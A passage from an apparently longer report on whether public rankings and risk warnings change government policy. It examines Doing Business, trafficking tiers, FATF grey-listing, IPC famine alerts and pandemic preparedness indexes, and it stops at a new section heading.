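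The pilot has not yet produced results on policy. The researchers were testing whether the system worked, and they had no control cities for comparing pollution or enforcement.

Low view counts do not prove that the approach will fail. The ordinary public complaints in China averaged fewer than one like or share, and regulators still replied to about one in six. But those posts went directly to the responsible office and named a plant that had broken the law. An alert that Kolkata's air is bad today gives a journalist little to ask an official about, and it relies on an estimate for an area about 40 kilometres across, which is too large to identify a source. The embassies' readings did not identify polluters either, but they came from a high-quality instrument and had the US government's backing.

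The Chicago team plans to encourage the accounts' followers to discuss pollution spikes and pressure local regulators. It eventually plans to run a randomised trial in many cities, which could show whether the Chinese result holds under other political systems if the alerts give people something specific to demand.

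## Do published rankings lead countries to change their laws?

The Chinese experiment showed that publicity can get local officials to enforce existing laws. Getting a national government to pass a new law is harder, because ministers have to draft it, find time for it in the legislature and overcome opposition from whoever profits from the current rules. The best evidence on whether a published index can do this comes from ratings of governments, which researchers have studied more closely than any other kind of index aimed directly at national policy. These ratings name the government responsible, but most measure how well it performs rather than how great a danger is. Even the Global Health Security Index scores countries on how ready they are for epidemics.

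### Data first, ranking later

The World Bank's Doing Business project measured how much time and money regulation cost a firm. From about 2001 the Bank published figures such as the number of procedures and days needed to start a company, without ranking countries. The 2005 report listed the top twenty countries and the worst performers, and the 2006 report ranked every country covered. Bank staff wrote in 2005 that a single rank created pressure to reform because "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

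Governments could look up their own figures years before the Bank began ranking countries in 2006, so researchers can partly separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the data. If reform sped up after the ranking began, a likely reason is that investors, voters and rival governments could now easily see which countries were behind.

Doshi and colleagues looked for such a change in 134 countries, using four measures of how hard it was to start a business: the number of procedures, the days needed, the cost and the legally required minimum capital. They adjusted for each country's usual level of regulation, income, growth, political system and World Bank loans. All four measures were lower after 2006 than before. But governments had already been easing these requirements, so a stricter analysis allowed for a steady yearly decline. In that analysis, only cost and the number of procedures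 showed a break from the trend in 2006. At first, cost fell about 5 percent more than expected from the trend, and the number of procedures about 2 percent more. Chance alone would produce gaps that large slightly more than one time in twenty. Because each year's level carries over into the next in this model, the extra reductions would grow to about 15 and 9 percent over several years.

Doshi and colleagues call the effects modest and argue that the test was a hard one to pass, because it counts any reform prompted by the 2005 lists as happening before the ranking. That is fair, but the analysis has no comparison group. The Bank ranked nearly every country at once, so anything else that encouraged deregulation around 2006 would look like an effect of the ranking. The share of countries that required fewer than six procedures to start a business rose from 13 percent in 2002 to half in 2014,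 and in the stricter analysis the steady trend accounts for more of the decline in procedures than the ranking does.

### Governments that set out to climb

Many governments openly tried to improve their rank in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index. Azerbaijan's president called the country's 2006 position "unacceptable" and sent a working group to the Bank to design reforms. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered the Russian government to move from 120th place to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. Doshi and colleagues collected 51 English-language news stories from 2016 that quoted senior officials from 26 countries on the ranking. Officials in half of those countries had publicly committed to a specific target rank. These stories are better evidence of an effect on policy than a speech that mentions the Doomsday Clock, because most of them linked the ranking to specific policy measures. However,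 they cover only governments that chose to talk about the ranking.

By 2015 more than 50 countries had a committee that used the Doing Business data to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014 these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 in countries without a committee. They rose 11 places in the ranking on average, while the others fell 13.

Governments keen on reform are also more likely to set up a committee, so the gap can't all be credited to the committees or the ranking. Doshi and colleagues checked that the two groups were similar in wealth, growth, World Bank loans, political system and starting rank, but none of these measures how much a president wants to deregulate. They also didn't know when each committee began work, so some committees may have started after the reforms.

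The gain in rank from each reform is stronger evidence that the ranking had an effect. Countries with committees rose about 1.03 places per reform, while the others rose about 0.55. A government that simply favored deregulation would have no particular reason to choose the reforms that raised its rank most, so the ranking probably influenced which reforms these governments chose, even if they would have made just as many without it.

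### What investors do with a bad rank

Governments often said they wanted a better rank to attract investment. To test whether investors care about the rank itself, Doshi and colleagues ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals, most of them portfolio managers. Everyone read the same four facts about an unnamed emerging economy: 7 percent growth, 6 percent inflation, 10 percent unemployment and an average income of $6,000. One group was also told that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, another that it ranked 130th, and a control group was not told its rank. All participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to recommend investing there.

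Investors who saw a rank of 30 gave scores 1.13 points higher than those who saw a rank of 130. The control group's scores were 0.98 points higher than those for 130 and could not be distinguished from those for 30. The bad rank therefore lowered scores much more than the good rank raised them. If investors behave this way outside the experiment, a government near the bottom has a strong reason to improve its rank, and one in the middle has less to gain.

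Real investors know far more about a country than four numbers, so a rank probably matters less to them. Doshi and colleagues say the experiment does not prove that a better rank brings in money. But the publicity effect only requires a minister to believe that it does. In the toy rule, S then includes the investment the minister expects to lose by leaving the country's rules unchanged.

### India's thirty places

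In India, a ranking became part of the government's programme. While campaigning for prime minister, Narendra Modi blamed the governing Congress Party for the country's poor rank in the World Bank's Doing Business index. After winning in 2014, he promised to raise India from 130th to 50th, and later to 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, a government department published 46 proposals that closely matched the components of the index. The government cut the time needed to register a business from 27 days to one, simplified licences and put applications online.

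Modi's government also began ranking India's states on how much of a 98-point reform plan they had carried out. The finance minister criticized an opponent who governed Bihar by pointing out that the state stood 21st while Gujarat, which Modi had run, was first. India later rose thirty places in the global ranking in one year and entered the top hundred for the first time, and Modi gave a major speech about it. The opposition leader Rahul Gandhi replied that the government should ask Indians whether doing business had become easier for them.

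Doshi and colleagues accept that Modi would have been a reformer anyway. The ranking gave him a list of things to change, a target that voters could check, and a way to press officials and state governments. In the toy rule's terms, the ranking lowered C. Without it, India would probably still have deregulated, but with different reforms and perhaps more slowly.

### Changing the rules on paper

Some evidence supports Gandhi's objection. The Bank scored the formal rules using questionnaires filled in by more than 12,500 lawyers and consultants in 190 countries. Doshi and colleagues cite a comparison with the Bank's own surveys of firms, which found that the formal rules were largely unrelated to what firms experienced. Some firms in countries ranked low for construction permits got their permits faster than firms in countries ranked higher.

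Broome, Homolar and Kranke (2017) also argue in *Bad science* that the ranking presented contested political values as neutral facts. A rule that protected workers counted against a country if it raised costs for firms, until objections from unions and the International Labour Organization led the Bank to drop the labour component. Broome and colleagues add that the top and bottom of the table hardly changed from year to year. A poor country could therefore reform for years and remain near the bottom, which limited how much the ranking could motivate it.

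The World Bank's own evaluation, *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, reached a mixed verdict. From 2010 on, governments in 184 economies made 2,960 reforms that the index recorded as improvements, and a low rank often led a government to ask the Bank for help. The evaluators also reviewed ten of the memos in which the Bank advised governments on raising their scores. The memos rarely drew on sources other than the index, so their advice risked missing the problems that most held businesses back. In Rwanda, for example, firms' more pressing problems included a lack of skills, expensive energy and high transport costs. In one country that had thoroughly streamlined its construction permitting, businesses reported that the process still ended in a meeting with an official who expected a bribe.

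In some countries the reforms later went beyond what the index measured. Morocco's reform committee moved on to other subjects, and Indonesia changed more than 70 laws affecting business. Afghanistan's reforms did not go further than the index.

Doshi and colleagues looked for gaming and found no systematic evidence of it. But a government can follow the rules and still improve its rank without helping anyone, for example by abolishing a procedure that firms had long been paying to avoid. The World Bank's Doing Business ranking clearly had effects in Fung and colleagues' sense, since governments changed their rules in response to it, but there is much less evidence that it was effective. The World Bank had already suspended the ranking when it published the evaluation, and it ended the ranking because of irregularities in the data.

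### Grades for fighting human trafficking

The US State Department's Trafficking in Persons Report grades countries from Tier 1, the best, to Tier 3, the worst. In 2004 the department added a watch list between Tier 2 and Tier 3. The Heritage Foundation's *How to Assess Human Trafficking in Asia* points out that the evaluation does not include the amount of trafficking in a country.

The United States wanted governments to make human trafficking a crime, which gives researchers a clear outcome to measure. Fewer than 10 percent of countries had criminalised trafficking when US monitoring began, and roughly 70 percent had by about 2012. Kelley and Simmons used data from 2000 to 2011 to estimate the chance that a country without a full anti-trafficking law would pass one in a given year. To count, a law had to cover both sex and labour trafficking of men, women and children, and set minimum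 sentences of three to five years.

Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass such a law in a given year as countries outside it. If a country outside the report had a hypothetical 5 percent chance each year, its chance of passing a law within five years would be about 23 percent. For a country in the report with 3.6 times that yearly chance, or 18 percent, it would be about 63 percent.

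Countries with bad grades tended to act faster. Countries on the watch list were more than four and a half times as likely to pass a law in a given year as countries outside the report, and those in Tier 3 were seven to eight times as likely. Countries in Tier 2 were less than twice as likely, and that difference could be due to chance. Falling to the watch list or below for the first time roughly doubled a country's yearly chance of passing a law by the third year. After Pakistan was upgraded from the watch list, its interior ministry said the upgrade had improved the country's stature before the world.

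The size of these effects is open to doubt, even though Kelley and Simmons adjusted for many differences between countries. Countries in Tier 1 were also 2.6 to 3.4 times as likely to pass a law as countries outside the report. Kelley and Simmons suggest that these governments wanted to keep their good grade, but countries in the report may also have differed from the rest in ways the analysis missed. For example, the study took its information on laws partly from the US reports, so it may have missed some laws in countries the reports did not cover. Other pressures, including a UN protocol adopted in 2000 and EU rules, also pushed governments towards the same law. The main results held when Kelley and Simmons left out EU members and when they left out the first four years of the report.

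American aid explains little of why countries passed laws after entering the report. Countries that received no US aid were also more likely to pass a law once they were in it, and among countries outside the report, aid made little difference to whether they passed one. Countries that passed laws did not get more aid afterwards. There is only weak evidence that aid strengthened the effect of being graded. The threat of sanctions could still have mattered, because governments could not be sure of a waiver. Some governments also want good relations with Washington for reasons other than aid. It is therefore hard to say whether the same grades would have worked if a small country or a charity had issued them.

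The grades did not lead every government to act. The Heritage Foundation's *A Call to Review Evaluation Methods in the Trafficking in Persons Report* notes that Malaysia spent four years on the watch list before an automatic downgrade to Tier 3 in 2014. It also calls for data on whether anti-trafficking programmes work. Kelley and Simmons measured laws because laws are easy to compare, and they describe criminalising trafficking as necessary but not sufficient. Their study does not show how many people the new laws protected.

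### A warning that banks act on

The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its lists are even closer to a risk indicator, because banks read them as a warning about the countries named. The grey list names countries that have serious weaknesses but have agreed to fix them under monitoring, and the black list names those that are not cooperating.

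Grey-listing places no formal restriction on transactions. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks do the enforcing by treating a listing as a sign of risk and moving money away from listed countries. Those countries compete with others for capital, so their governments change their laws to get it back. Morse found that listing led international banks to move money away and significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism.

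Few listed governments held out for long. The task force removed Myanmar from its list of the worst cases in February 2016, and for nearly five years afterwards that list named only Iran and North Korea (Morse, 2022). Both were already largely cut off from international banking, so a further warning to banks could have little effect on them. This fits the theory that the lists work through pressure from banks, though two countries at odds with most of the world might have ignored any list.

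Researchers disagree about how strongly banks react. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026), a working paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, reviews earlier studies. One, covering 126 countries, found no consistent effect of grey-listing on the growth of foreign banks' claims, while another, using monthly payment records, found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments. The effect is hard to measure partly because the task force lists countries for having weak controls, which might deter banks even without a listing. Banks may also leave during the long evaluation before a listing, which would make the listing itself appear to have little effect.

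Lagarda and Verastegui tried to get around this by looking for a sudden change on the date of publication, using machine learning to choose which other economic influences to adjust for. They found that money flowing into a country fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP after grey-listing. The fall was concentrated in emerging and developing countries and in those most open to trade and foreign capital. When the task force took a country off the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflow returned.

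This is good evidence that the threat is real, at least for some countries, but it concerns money rather than laws. Lagarda and Verastegui did not test whether the governments that lost most passed laws soonest, and they say their results do not show that grey-listing reduces money laundering. The task force's work can also benefit countries. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, used differences in when the task force evaluated countries to estimate the effects of evaluation. They found that trade between countries fell by 4 percent on average after an evaluation, while foreign direct investment rose by 8 percent. A government may therefore expect stricter rules to attract investors as well as get it off a list.

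The task force has had the same problem as Doing Business, with countries adopting rules but not putting them into practice. Its new round of evaluations, which began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years, puts more weight on whether a country's controls work. Governments may find it harder to make controls work than to pass a law.

### Rivals, ministries and rewards

Rankings seem to work best when a government can see itself losing to a rival. In a separate experiment, Doshi and colleagues told Indian citizens that their country ranked 130th in Doing Business and varied what they said about China's rank. People who heard that China ranked high thought it more important for India to do well. Falling below a pass mark can have the same effect as losing to a rival, as seen when countries first dropped to the trafficking watch list. The Doomsday Clock gives one reading for the whole world,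 so no single government can fall behind a rival or fail a standard.

The changes governments made were also ones a ministry could carry out. A justice minister can draft a trafficking law, and a commerce department can cut the days needed to register a company. Neither can quickly end bribery or give a country cheap energy, and the indexes had less success with such problems. A risk indicator that measures what a ministry can fix is more likely to change policy, but the change may do little to reduce the danger.

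In each case, outsiders could also reward an improvement or punish a failure: investors for Doing Business, banks for the grey list and the United States for the trafficking grades. It is less clear how large the reward has to be. US aid made little difference to the trafficking results, and no one has shown that moving up the Doing Business table by itself brought in much investment. Expecting a reward may be enough for a while, but a government that reforms and sees no benefit has less reason to reform again.

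These conditions come from three lists that had powerful sponsors and that researchers chose to study partly because they seemed influential. In AidData's survey of officials, governance indexes from non-governmental organisations scored near the bottom for influence, although they too compared countries with their neighbours. The average ranking probably changes far fewer laws than these three did.

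## Why are warnings of famine and pandemic often not acted on in time?

To act on a warning of famine or pandemic, a government has to spend money on a crisis that may never happen, whereas rankings are based on what it has already done. With famine, the government that can pay is often a foreign donor whose own voters are in no danger.

### What the IPC's five phases mean

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a scale of alert levels for hunger that began in Somalia in 2004 and is now used in more than 30 countries. In each country, a working group of government officials, UN staff and charities studies data on diets, incomes, malnutrition and deaths, and agrees on a phase for each area: 1 (minimal), 2 (stressed), 3 (crisis), 4 (emergency) or 5 (famine). An area's phase is the worst one that at least a fifth of its people have reached. At phase 3, households go short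 of food or sell things they need to earn a living. At phase 4, they may eat the seeds meant for planting or sell their last breeding animal, according to FSIN's *Global Report on Food Crises 2023* (2023).

A finding of famine always comes late because two of its three thresholds depend on people already being malnourished or dead. Under the thresholds in an IPC fact sheet (2024), at least 20 percent of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. In a town of 100,000 people, the death threshold is 20 a day. At phase 1, the lowest on the IPC scale, a town of that size has fewer than five deaths a day from all causes.

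A country's working group cannot classify a famine alone. A Famine Review Committee of four to six independent experts must first examine the evidence, which usually takes two to three weeks, according to *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* (2024) from the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET). If there is clear evidence that an area has crossed only two of the three famine thresholds, the committee can still find famine if the area has probably crossed the third. Governments and senior UN officials, not the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), then make the formal declaration, as Michigan Public's *A declaration of famine is rare* (2025) explains, although many writers also call the committee's finding a declaration. The World Food Programme counts five confirmed famines since 2011: Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017 and 2020,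 Sudan from 2024 and Gaza in 2025.

A famine declaration describes current conditions. A projection means that famine is the most likely outcome at some point in the next few months, while a "risk of famine" warning means only that famine is a realistic possibility if things go worse than expected. In September 2026, for example, the IPC's *Somalia* (2026) warned of a risk of famine among displaced people in the town of Baidoa if El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall, brought severe flooding. The worst flooding did not come, and in November the analysts withdrew the warning but kept the displaced people at phase 4, as allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026) reported. A donor could easily take the withdrawal as proof of a false alarm, even though the analysts had never said that famine was likely.

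### Eleven months of warnings in Somalia

In August 2010 FEWS NET and a UN unit that monitors food in Somalia began warning of a crisis in 2011. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey 2012), a study for the think tank Chatham House, reports that the two bodies produced 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to agencies and donors over the next eleven months. They first warned that the April to June 2011 rains might be poor, which would lead to an extreme crisis. Later they said that famine was possible if those rains failed, and then that the worst case was happening.

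Donations to the joint UN appeal for Somalia hardly changed, and neither did the amount agencies asked for. On 20 July 2011 the UN declared famine in two regions, and it added four more over the next two months. Donors had given $309 million to the appeal by the first declaration. A month later the total was $625 million, so they had given slightly more in that month than in the previous seven.

The famine killed more than a quarter of a million people, half of them children under five, according to FSIN, a network of agencies that monitor food crises. About 43 percent of the deaths, more than 100,000, occurred before the criteria for famine were met.

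Aid agencies, like donors, were slow to act. They had just finished the annual negotiations over their joint appeal when the warnings became serious, and they hoped for decent rain rather than start again. One person told Bailey that launching a new appeal when donors had funded only 35 percent of the existing one "would have looked ridiculous". Malnutrition in much of Somalia was also above the emergency threshold every year, and an aid worker complained that "the map of Somalia is painted red every year". The US terrorism alert had the same defect because it never fell below yellow, though the constant warnings in Somalia were accurate.

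Money alone could not have got aid to everyone, because the Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled the areas where famine took hold and had banned the World Food Programme and most of the large international charities.

### Does a declaration bring in money?

Many aid workers concluded from the 2011 famine in Somalia that donors respond only to an official declaration of famine, so some called for an earlier declaration during the country's 2022 drought. The Feinstein International Center's *Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?* tested this idea on 16 alerts between 2011 and 2022. It compared the money that donors paid or committed to the country in the four months before each alert with the money in the four months that began with it. The table shows seven of the alerts.

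| Place and date | Kind of alert | Four months before ($ million) | Four months after ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, July 2011 | Famine declared | 94 | 1,028 |
| South Sudan, February 2017 | Famine declared | 343 | 495 |
| Pibor, South Sudan, December 2020 | Famine likely | 249 | 197 |
| Somalia, January 2017 | Famine projected | 202 | 570 |
| Somalia, April 2022 | Risk of famine | 366 | 1,107 |
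| Madagascar, July 2021 | Risk of famine | 70 | 47 |
| Tigray, Ethiopia, July 2021 | Risk of famine | 737 | 588 |

Funding rose after seven of the 16 alerts and fell after nine. It rose elevenfold in Somalia in 2011, and no rise since has come close. Even the 45 percent rise in South Sudan in 2017 may reflect timing, because the country received about $1.2 billion in each year from 2016 to 2018. The figures cover whole countries, so they don't show money that agencies moved to the worst-hit area within a country, as happened to some extent in both South Sudanese cases.

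The Tufts researchers think warnings have had more effect on funding than declarations. Funding at least doubled after three of the eight projections and risk warnings, and after one of the four declarations and "famine likely" findings, but with so few cases that difference could easily be chance. The clearest pattern is that donors respond more to Somalia than to other countries. Two of the three warnings followed by a doubling concerned Somalia, as did the one declaration.

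The result for 2011 is also hard to interpret, because the US government eased legal restrictions on aid at about the time of the famine declaration, after months of negotiation. US law made it a crime to do business with al-Shabaab, and aid workers whose supplies ended up with the group risked up to 15 years in prison. Aid to the region fell by half between 2008 and 2011, mostly because the United States gave less.

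The Tufts researchers call this timing "somewhat coincidental". If they are right, part of the money would have arrived in the summer of 2011 anyway. Bailey thinks the declaration and the news coverage made it politically harder for Washington to keep blocking aid. If so, the declaration changed policy in the strict sense, because it helped loosen a counter-terrorism rule as well as raise money. Neither explanation can be ruled out, because the declaration, the news coverage and the new rule all came within weeks of each other.

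Somalia in 2017 is the best evidence that a warning can be enough to prompt timely action. In January, the IPC system projected famine. Donors nearly tripled their funding over the next four months, and no famine followed. Much of the extra money came from Britain's aid ministry. Researchers think donors acted quickly partly because they remembered Somalia's 2011 famine.

The published warning may have had little to do with the 2022 increase, though it looks similar. The biggest sum came from the US aid agency, USAID, which told the researchers that it had relied on internal messages from FEWS NET going back to late 2021. The information in those messages seems to have influenced funding regardless of publication. Even with that money, the drought caused an estimated 43,000 excess deaths in 2022. The total would probably have been far higher without it, though no study has a comparison that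 could show by how much.

### One country, province by province

Comparing countries before and after an alert doesn't separate the alert's effect from other changes at the time. *Hearing the Alarm* (Kim, 2026) comes closer to isolating that effect by comparing provinces within Afghanistan. The IPC classified all 34 provinces from 2017 to 2022, and 19 of them reached phase 4 at least once. Kim used difference-in-differences to compare provinces that had just moved from phase 3 to phase 4 with provinces that had not. Aid to the two groups had followed similar trends in the ten months before the move.

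Aid to a province rose by about $285,000 to $369,000 a month over the first three months after it reached phase 4. The increase peaked in the second month, at between $539,000 and $731,000, and then shrank until chance could explain it. Aid did not rise in the same way after jumps in war deaths or food prices, or after severe drought. Kim concludes that donors were responding to the classification itself. This is plausible, but with only 34 provinces the study could easily have missed a moderate response to those other shocks.

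The extra money was tiny compared with the need. It came to roughly $0.8 to $1.1 million per province over three months, while the number of people in phase 4 in an average affected province rose by about 107,000. That is $8 to $10 for each additional person, or about $3 a month. Kim puts the cost of food in Afghanistan at $2.94 a day, so the increase would buy about one day's food a month. Poor rural families can probably eat for less, but even at a third of that cost, the increase would buy about three days' food a month.

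Kim's main problem was that only 658 of the 3,017 aid records, or 22 percent, named the province where the money went. The aid in the other records may have followed the alerts more closely, less closely or not at all. Donors may also have become more likely to name a province once it was officially in an emergency, in which case some of the measured rise would reflect better record-keeping rather than more aid. The estimated increase was about ten times larger for provinces that reached phase 4 after the Taliban's offensive began in May 2021 than for provinces that reached it earlier, although neither estimate is precise. Afghanistan was constantly in the news after the offensive began, and donors may respond less to a phase 4 alert in a country that gets less coverage.

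### Why waiting suits donors

Bailey, who interviewed 30 people working for donors, aid agencies and warning systems, thinks the warnings were good enough but the incentives were wrong. A cost comparison he cites from Wajir, a district of Kenya, shows how wrong the incentives were. A late emergency response to a severe drought there would cost about $257 million, while early action would cost $85 million. If early action removes the need for the emergency response, a donor who cares only about money should act early whenever the chance of a crisis is above 85/257, or 33 percent. In southern Ethiopia, where the figures are $1,614 million and $209 million, the threshold is only 13 percent. Counting the lives saved would lower both thresholds.

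If an official in a donor government funds early help and the crisis never comes, the official has visibly wasted taxpayers' money, and colleagues can trace the decision to that person. If early help prevents the crisis, critics can say that there never would have been one. Responding late carries little personal risk, since many donors are late together and nobody blames any one official. An agency worker told Bailey that asking officials for early money meant asking them to "put their jobs on the line". In the toy rule, the risk of blame adds to C, the cost of acting, while S, the political cost of doing nothing, stays close to zero until people start dying. With terrorism alerts, fear of blame had the opposite effect and pushed officials to warn too often.

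Politicians have similar reasons to wait. News coverage can suddenly make inaction politically damaging, and one person told Bailey that a minister's office once called with orders to find "something to spend 10 million on by the afternoon". But television news relies on pictures of suffering, which do not exist while a famine is still preventable. Before the 2010 food crisis in Niger, a charity struggled to get a reporter there because there was no "dead cattle and cracked earth" to film.

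Researchers disagree about how much news coverage affects aid. Some of the studies Bailey reviews found that donors' security interests mattered more, and that coverage had only a marginal influence on US disaster aid between 1964 and 1995. Dellmuth and Rost, in *How United Nations humanitarian funds can unlock more aid*, analysed UN appeals from 2000 to 2021 and found media coverage to be the most consistent influence on funding. Donors met a share of the appeal that was 24 percentage points higher for a crisis with about 100,000 news articles a year than for one with 100. However, heavily covered crises also tend to be the ones donors already care about, and although Dellmuth and Rost adjusted for several measures of need and politics, such adjustments are never complete. They also found that donors give more where need is more severe.

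Foreign policy can change how donors respond to the same kind of warning, as it did in Ethiopia. Donors reacted slowly to the country's food crisis in 2000, when they were frustrated by its war with Eritrea. They reacted much faster and gave more in 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made Ethiopia an important partner against terrorism. Preventing a famine there now mattered more to donors, which means that L in the toy rule had risen.

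A lack of trust between donors and agencies also weakens the warnings. Donors suspect agencies of exaggerating and discount their requests, and agencies that expect this have a reason to exaggerate. Analysts also come under pressure over figures close to an IPC threshold. In the follow-up study *Managing Famine Risk*, Bailey (2013) adds that the government of a hungry country may suppress warnings that damage its record, or ignore those about communities whose votes it does not need. He calls delay "often a politically rational strategy" for both donor governments and the governments of hungry countries.

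One of Bailey's proposed remedies is to rank donor governments by how readily they pay for early action. The ranking would be a public risk indicator like those that embarrassed governments over trafficking, but it would rate the governments that receive the warnings. He also wants charities to praise governments that pay early, because they give up the credit they would get for a dramatic rescue.

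### Budgets fixed before the warning

Donors often blame the timing of their budgets. They told the Tufts researchers that they had mostly settled their humanitarian budgets long before the money reached anyone, so a mid-year alert could do little. If they are right, even an official with perfect incentives would fail to respond in time. South Sudan's steady $1.2 billion a year fits this explanation. So does north-eastern Nigeria, where donors had already allocated most of the money for 2017 when analysts concluded in late 2016 that there had probably been a famine. In Afghanistan, 71 percent of the aid that Kim studied was money that donors had moved from existing budgets.

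But the budgets are not completely fixed. Most donors keep some money in reserve because crises are hard to predict, and Somalia received large additional sums in 2017 and 2022. The size of the reserve is a political choice, made by the same ministers who fear blame for waste. Fixed budgets therefore explain why a particular warning is not acted on, and the incentives Bailey describes help explain why donors keep their budgets that way. One response is to have funds pay out automatically when a trigger is reached, so that no one has to make the decision when the warning comes.

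The reserves are probably smaller now. Global humanitarian funding fell from $37 billion in 2024 to $21 billion in 2025, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Global Collapse in Funding for the Food Insecure*. In August 2026 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said that donors had made only about $300 million available for Somalia, compared with $2.2 billion in the similar drought of 2022 (The Straits Times, *Somalia malnutrition response hit by more than 80% funding drop*). Donors had taken warnings about Somalia more seriously than those about any other country. Food and nutrition aid to the five places with the gravest hunger fell by 62 percent between 2022 and 2025 (The National, *UN warns of worsening hunger in Middle East*, 2026). The cuts are also damaging the surveys on which the warnings depend, according to a UN official quoted in *UN warns famine risks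 rising as hunger hotspots increase* (Schoenthaler, 2026).

### The countries that ranked best prepared for a pandemic

Donors who ignore a famine warning are usually putting their own budgets ahead of strangers. Governments also waited in 2020, even though a pandemic threatens their own voters and should give them a much stronger incentive to act early. The World Health Organization issued its highest formal alarm over the new coronavirus on 30 January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021), in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*, called February a lost month because many countries chose to wait and see, acting only when their hospitals began to fill.

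The Global Health Security Index, a new public rating of countries' readiness for epidemics, came out in October 2019, three months before that alarm. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced it with the research arm of The Economist. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, the strength of their health systems, their compliance with international norms, and their political and economic risks. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The average was 40.2, and the Index warned that no country was fully prepared.

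The Index's ranking got more attention than its warning. On 26 February 2020 President Trump held up a chart from the Index at a press conference and pointed out that the United States was rated number one. The same Index rated the United States near the bottom for access to healthcare, but a single overall rank hides such details. In the toy rule, a reassuring reading lowers p and makes action less likely. The Index probably did little harm in this way, because it appeared only weeks before the virus, both governments had neglected their preparations for years, and Trump had other reasons to play down the danger.

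The United States and the United Kingdom then suffered some of the highest death tolls among rich countries, which led researchers to ask whether the Index measured anything useful. Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that it did not predict how 36 mostly rich countries fared in the early months of the pandemic. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), published in The Lancet, covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or deaths per infection. It also found that countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

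These comparisons were unfair to high-scoring countries in two ways. Rich countries test more people and record deaths more completely, and they have more old people, whom the virus was far more likely to kill. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in BMJ Global Health, adjusted for age and used estimates of excess deaths, which include those not recorded as Covid-19. Countries with higher scores then had fewer deaths, although the United States still did much worse than expected from its score. Some of these researchers had worked on the Index, so they had an interest in the result, but both corrections are reasonable.

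Together, the studies suggest that the Index gave some valid information about laboratories, laws and hospitals, but did not measure whether leaders would use them or whether citizens would cooperate. Ministers needed both kinds of information to judge how their country would cope in a pandemic.

### A danger at the top of the British list

Since 2008 the British government has published a National Risk Register, a public version of a secret assessment of the emergencies the country might face. Pandemic influenza was among the gravest risks in it from the start. According to the 2017 edition, an influenza pandemic could make up to half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. The same edition listed other new infectious diseases as a separate and much smaller risk, with perhaps several thousand people ill and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19, which belonged to that second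 category, killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, in 2024. Its central finding was that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". In 2019, people at home and abroad widely believed that the country was among the best prepared in the world, a belief the inquiry called "dangerously mistaken".

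The Inquiry traced much of this to how officials assessed the risk. They relied on one scenario, a reasonable worst case for pandemic influenza. They planned to cope with the resulting deaths and illness, and gave too little thought to stopping a disease from spreading, because influenza moves so fast that they expected containment to fail. A coronavirus left more time for containment, but the country had no system of testing and contact tracing that could be expanded quickly. Officials also paid too little attention to how one emergency sets off others, to people who were already vulnerable, and to the economic and social effects of the countermeasures.

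The UK government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and ministers virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. Responsibility was spread across a complicated set of committees and agencies. In 2016 the government ran Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic and found that the country could not cope with one. By 2020 officials had carried out only some of its recommendations, partly because the government had moved staff to planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. Ministers also heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge the advice enough.

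Unlike the donors in 2011, the British government had accepted the warning, written a plan, and stocked antiviral drugs and protective equipment for influenza. In Fung and colleagues' terms, the risk register may have had an effect, but it was not effective, because it classed the danger as influenza and so led the government to prepare for a different disease from the one that came. A register that warned of any fast-spreading respiratory infection might have led to better plans. It might also have gone unused, since publishing the register put little public pressure on ministers to show that they were ready.

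South Korea prepared better after a real outbreak. In 2015, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) infected 186 people there and killed 38, and the government was widely criticised for its response. It then changed the law to allow emergency approval of new tests, and expanded contact tracing. When Covid-19 arrived, South Korea was testing and tracing on a large scale within weeks. It had ranked ninth in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, while the United Kingdom had ranked second.

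The Inquiry's recommendations are meant to create some of that pressure without an outbreak. They include replacing the single worst case with a range of scenarios, holding a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and publishing the findings, and setting up an independent body to advise and report on preparedness. The government held a large national exercise, Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025.

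## Can publication reduce a danger without any change in policy?

In most of the cases so far, nobody became safer until a government acted. But a factory, restaurant or hospital can reduce the danger it causes without a new law, if a published figure gives its managers a reason to. The toy rule still applies, but S now stands for lost sales, a lower share price or embarrassment in front of colleagues. A law often forces the institution to publish the figure, so the question is whether publication can then reduce the danger without any further change in policy.

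### Pounds of toxic chemicals

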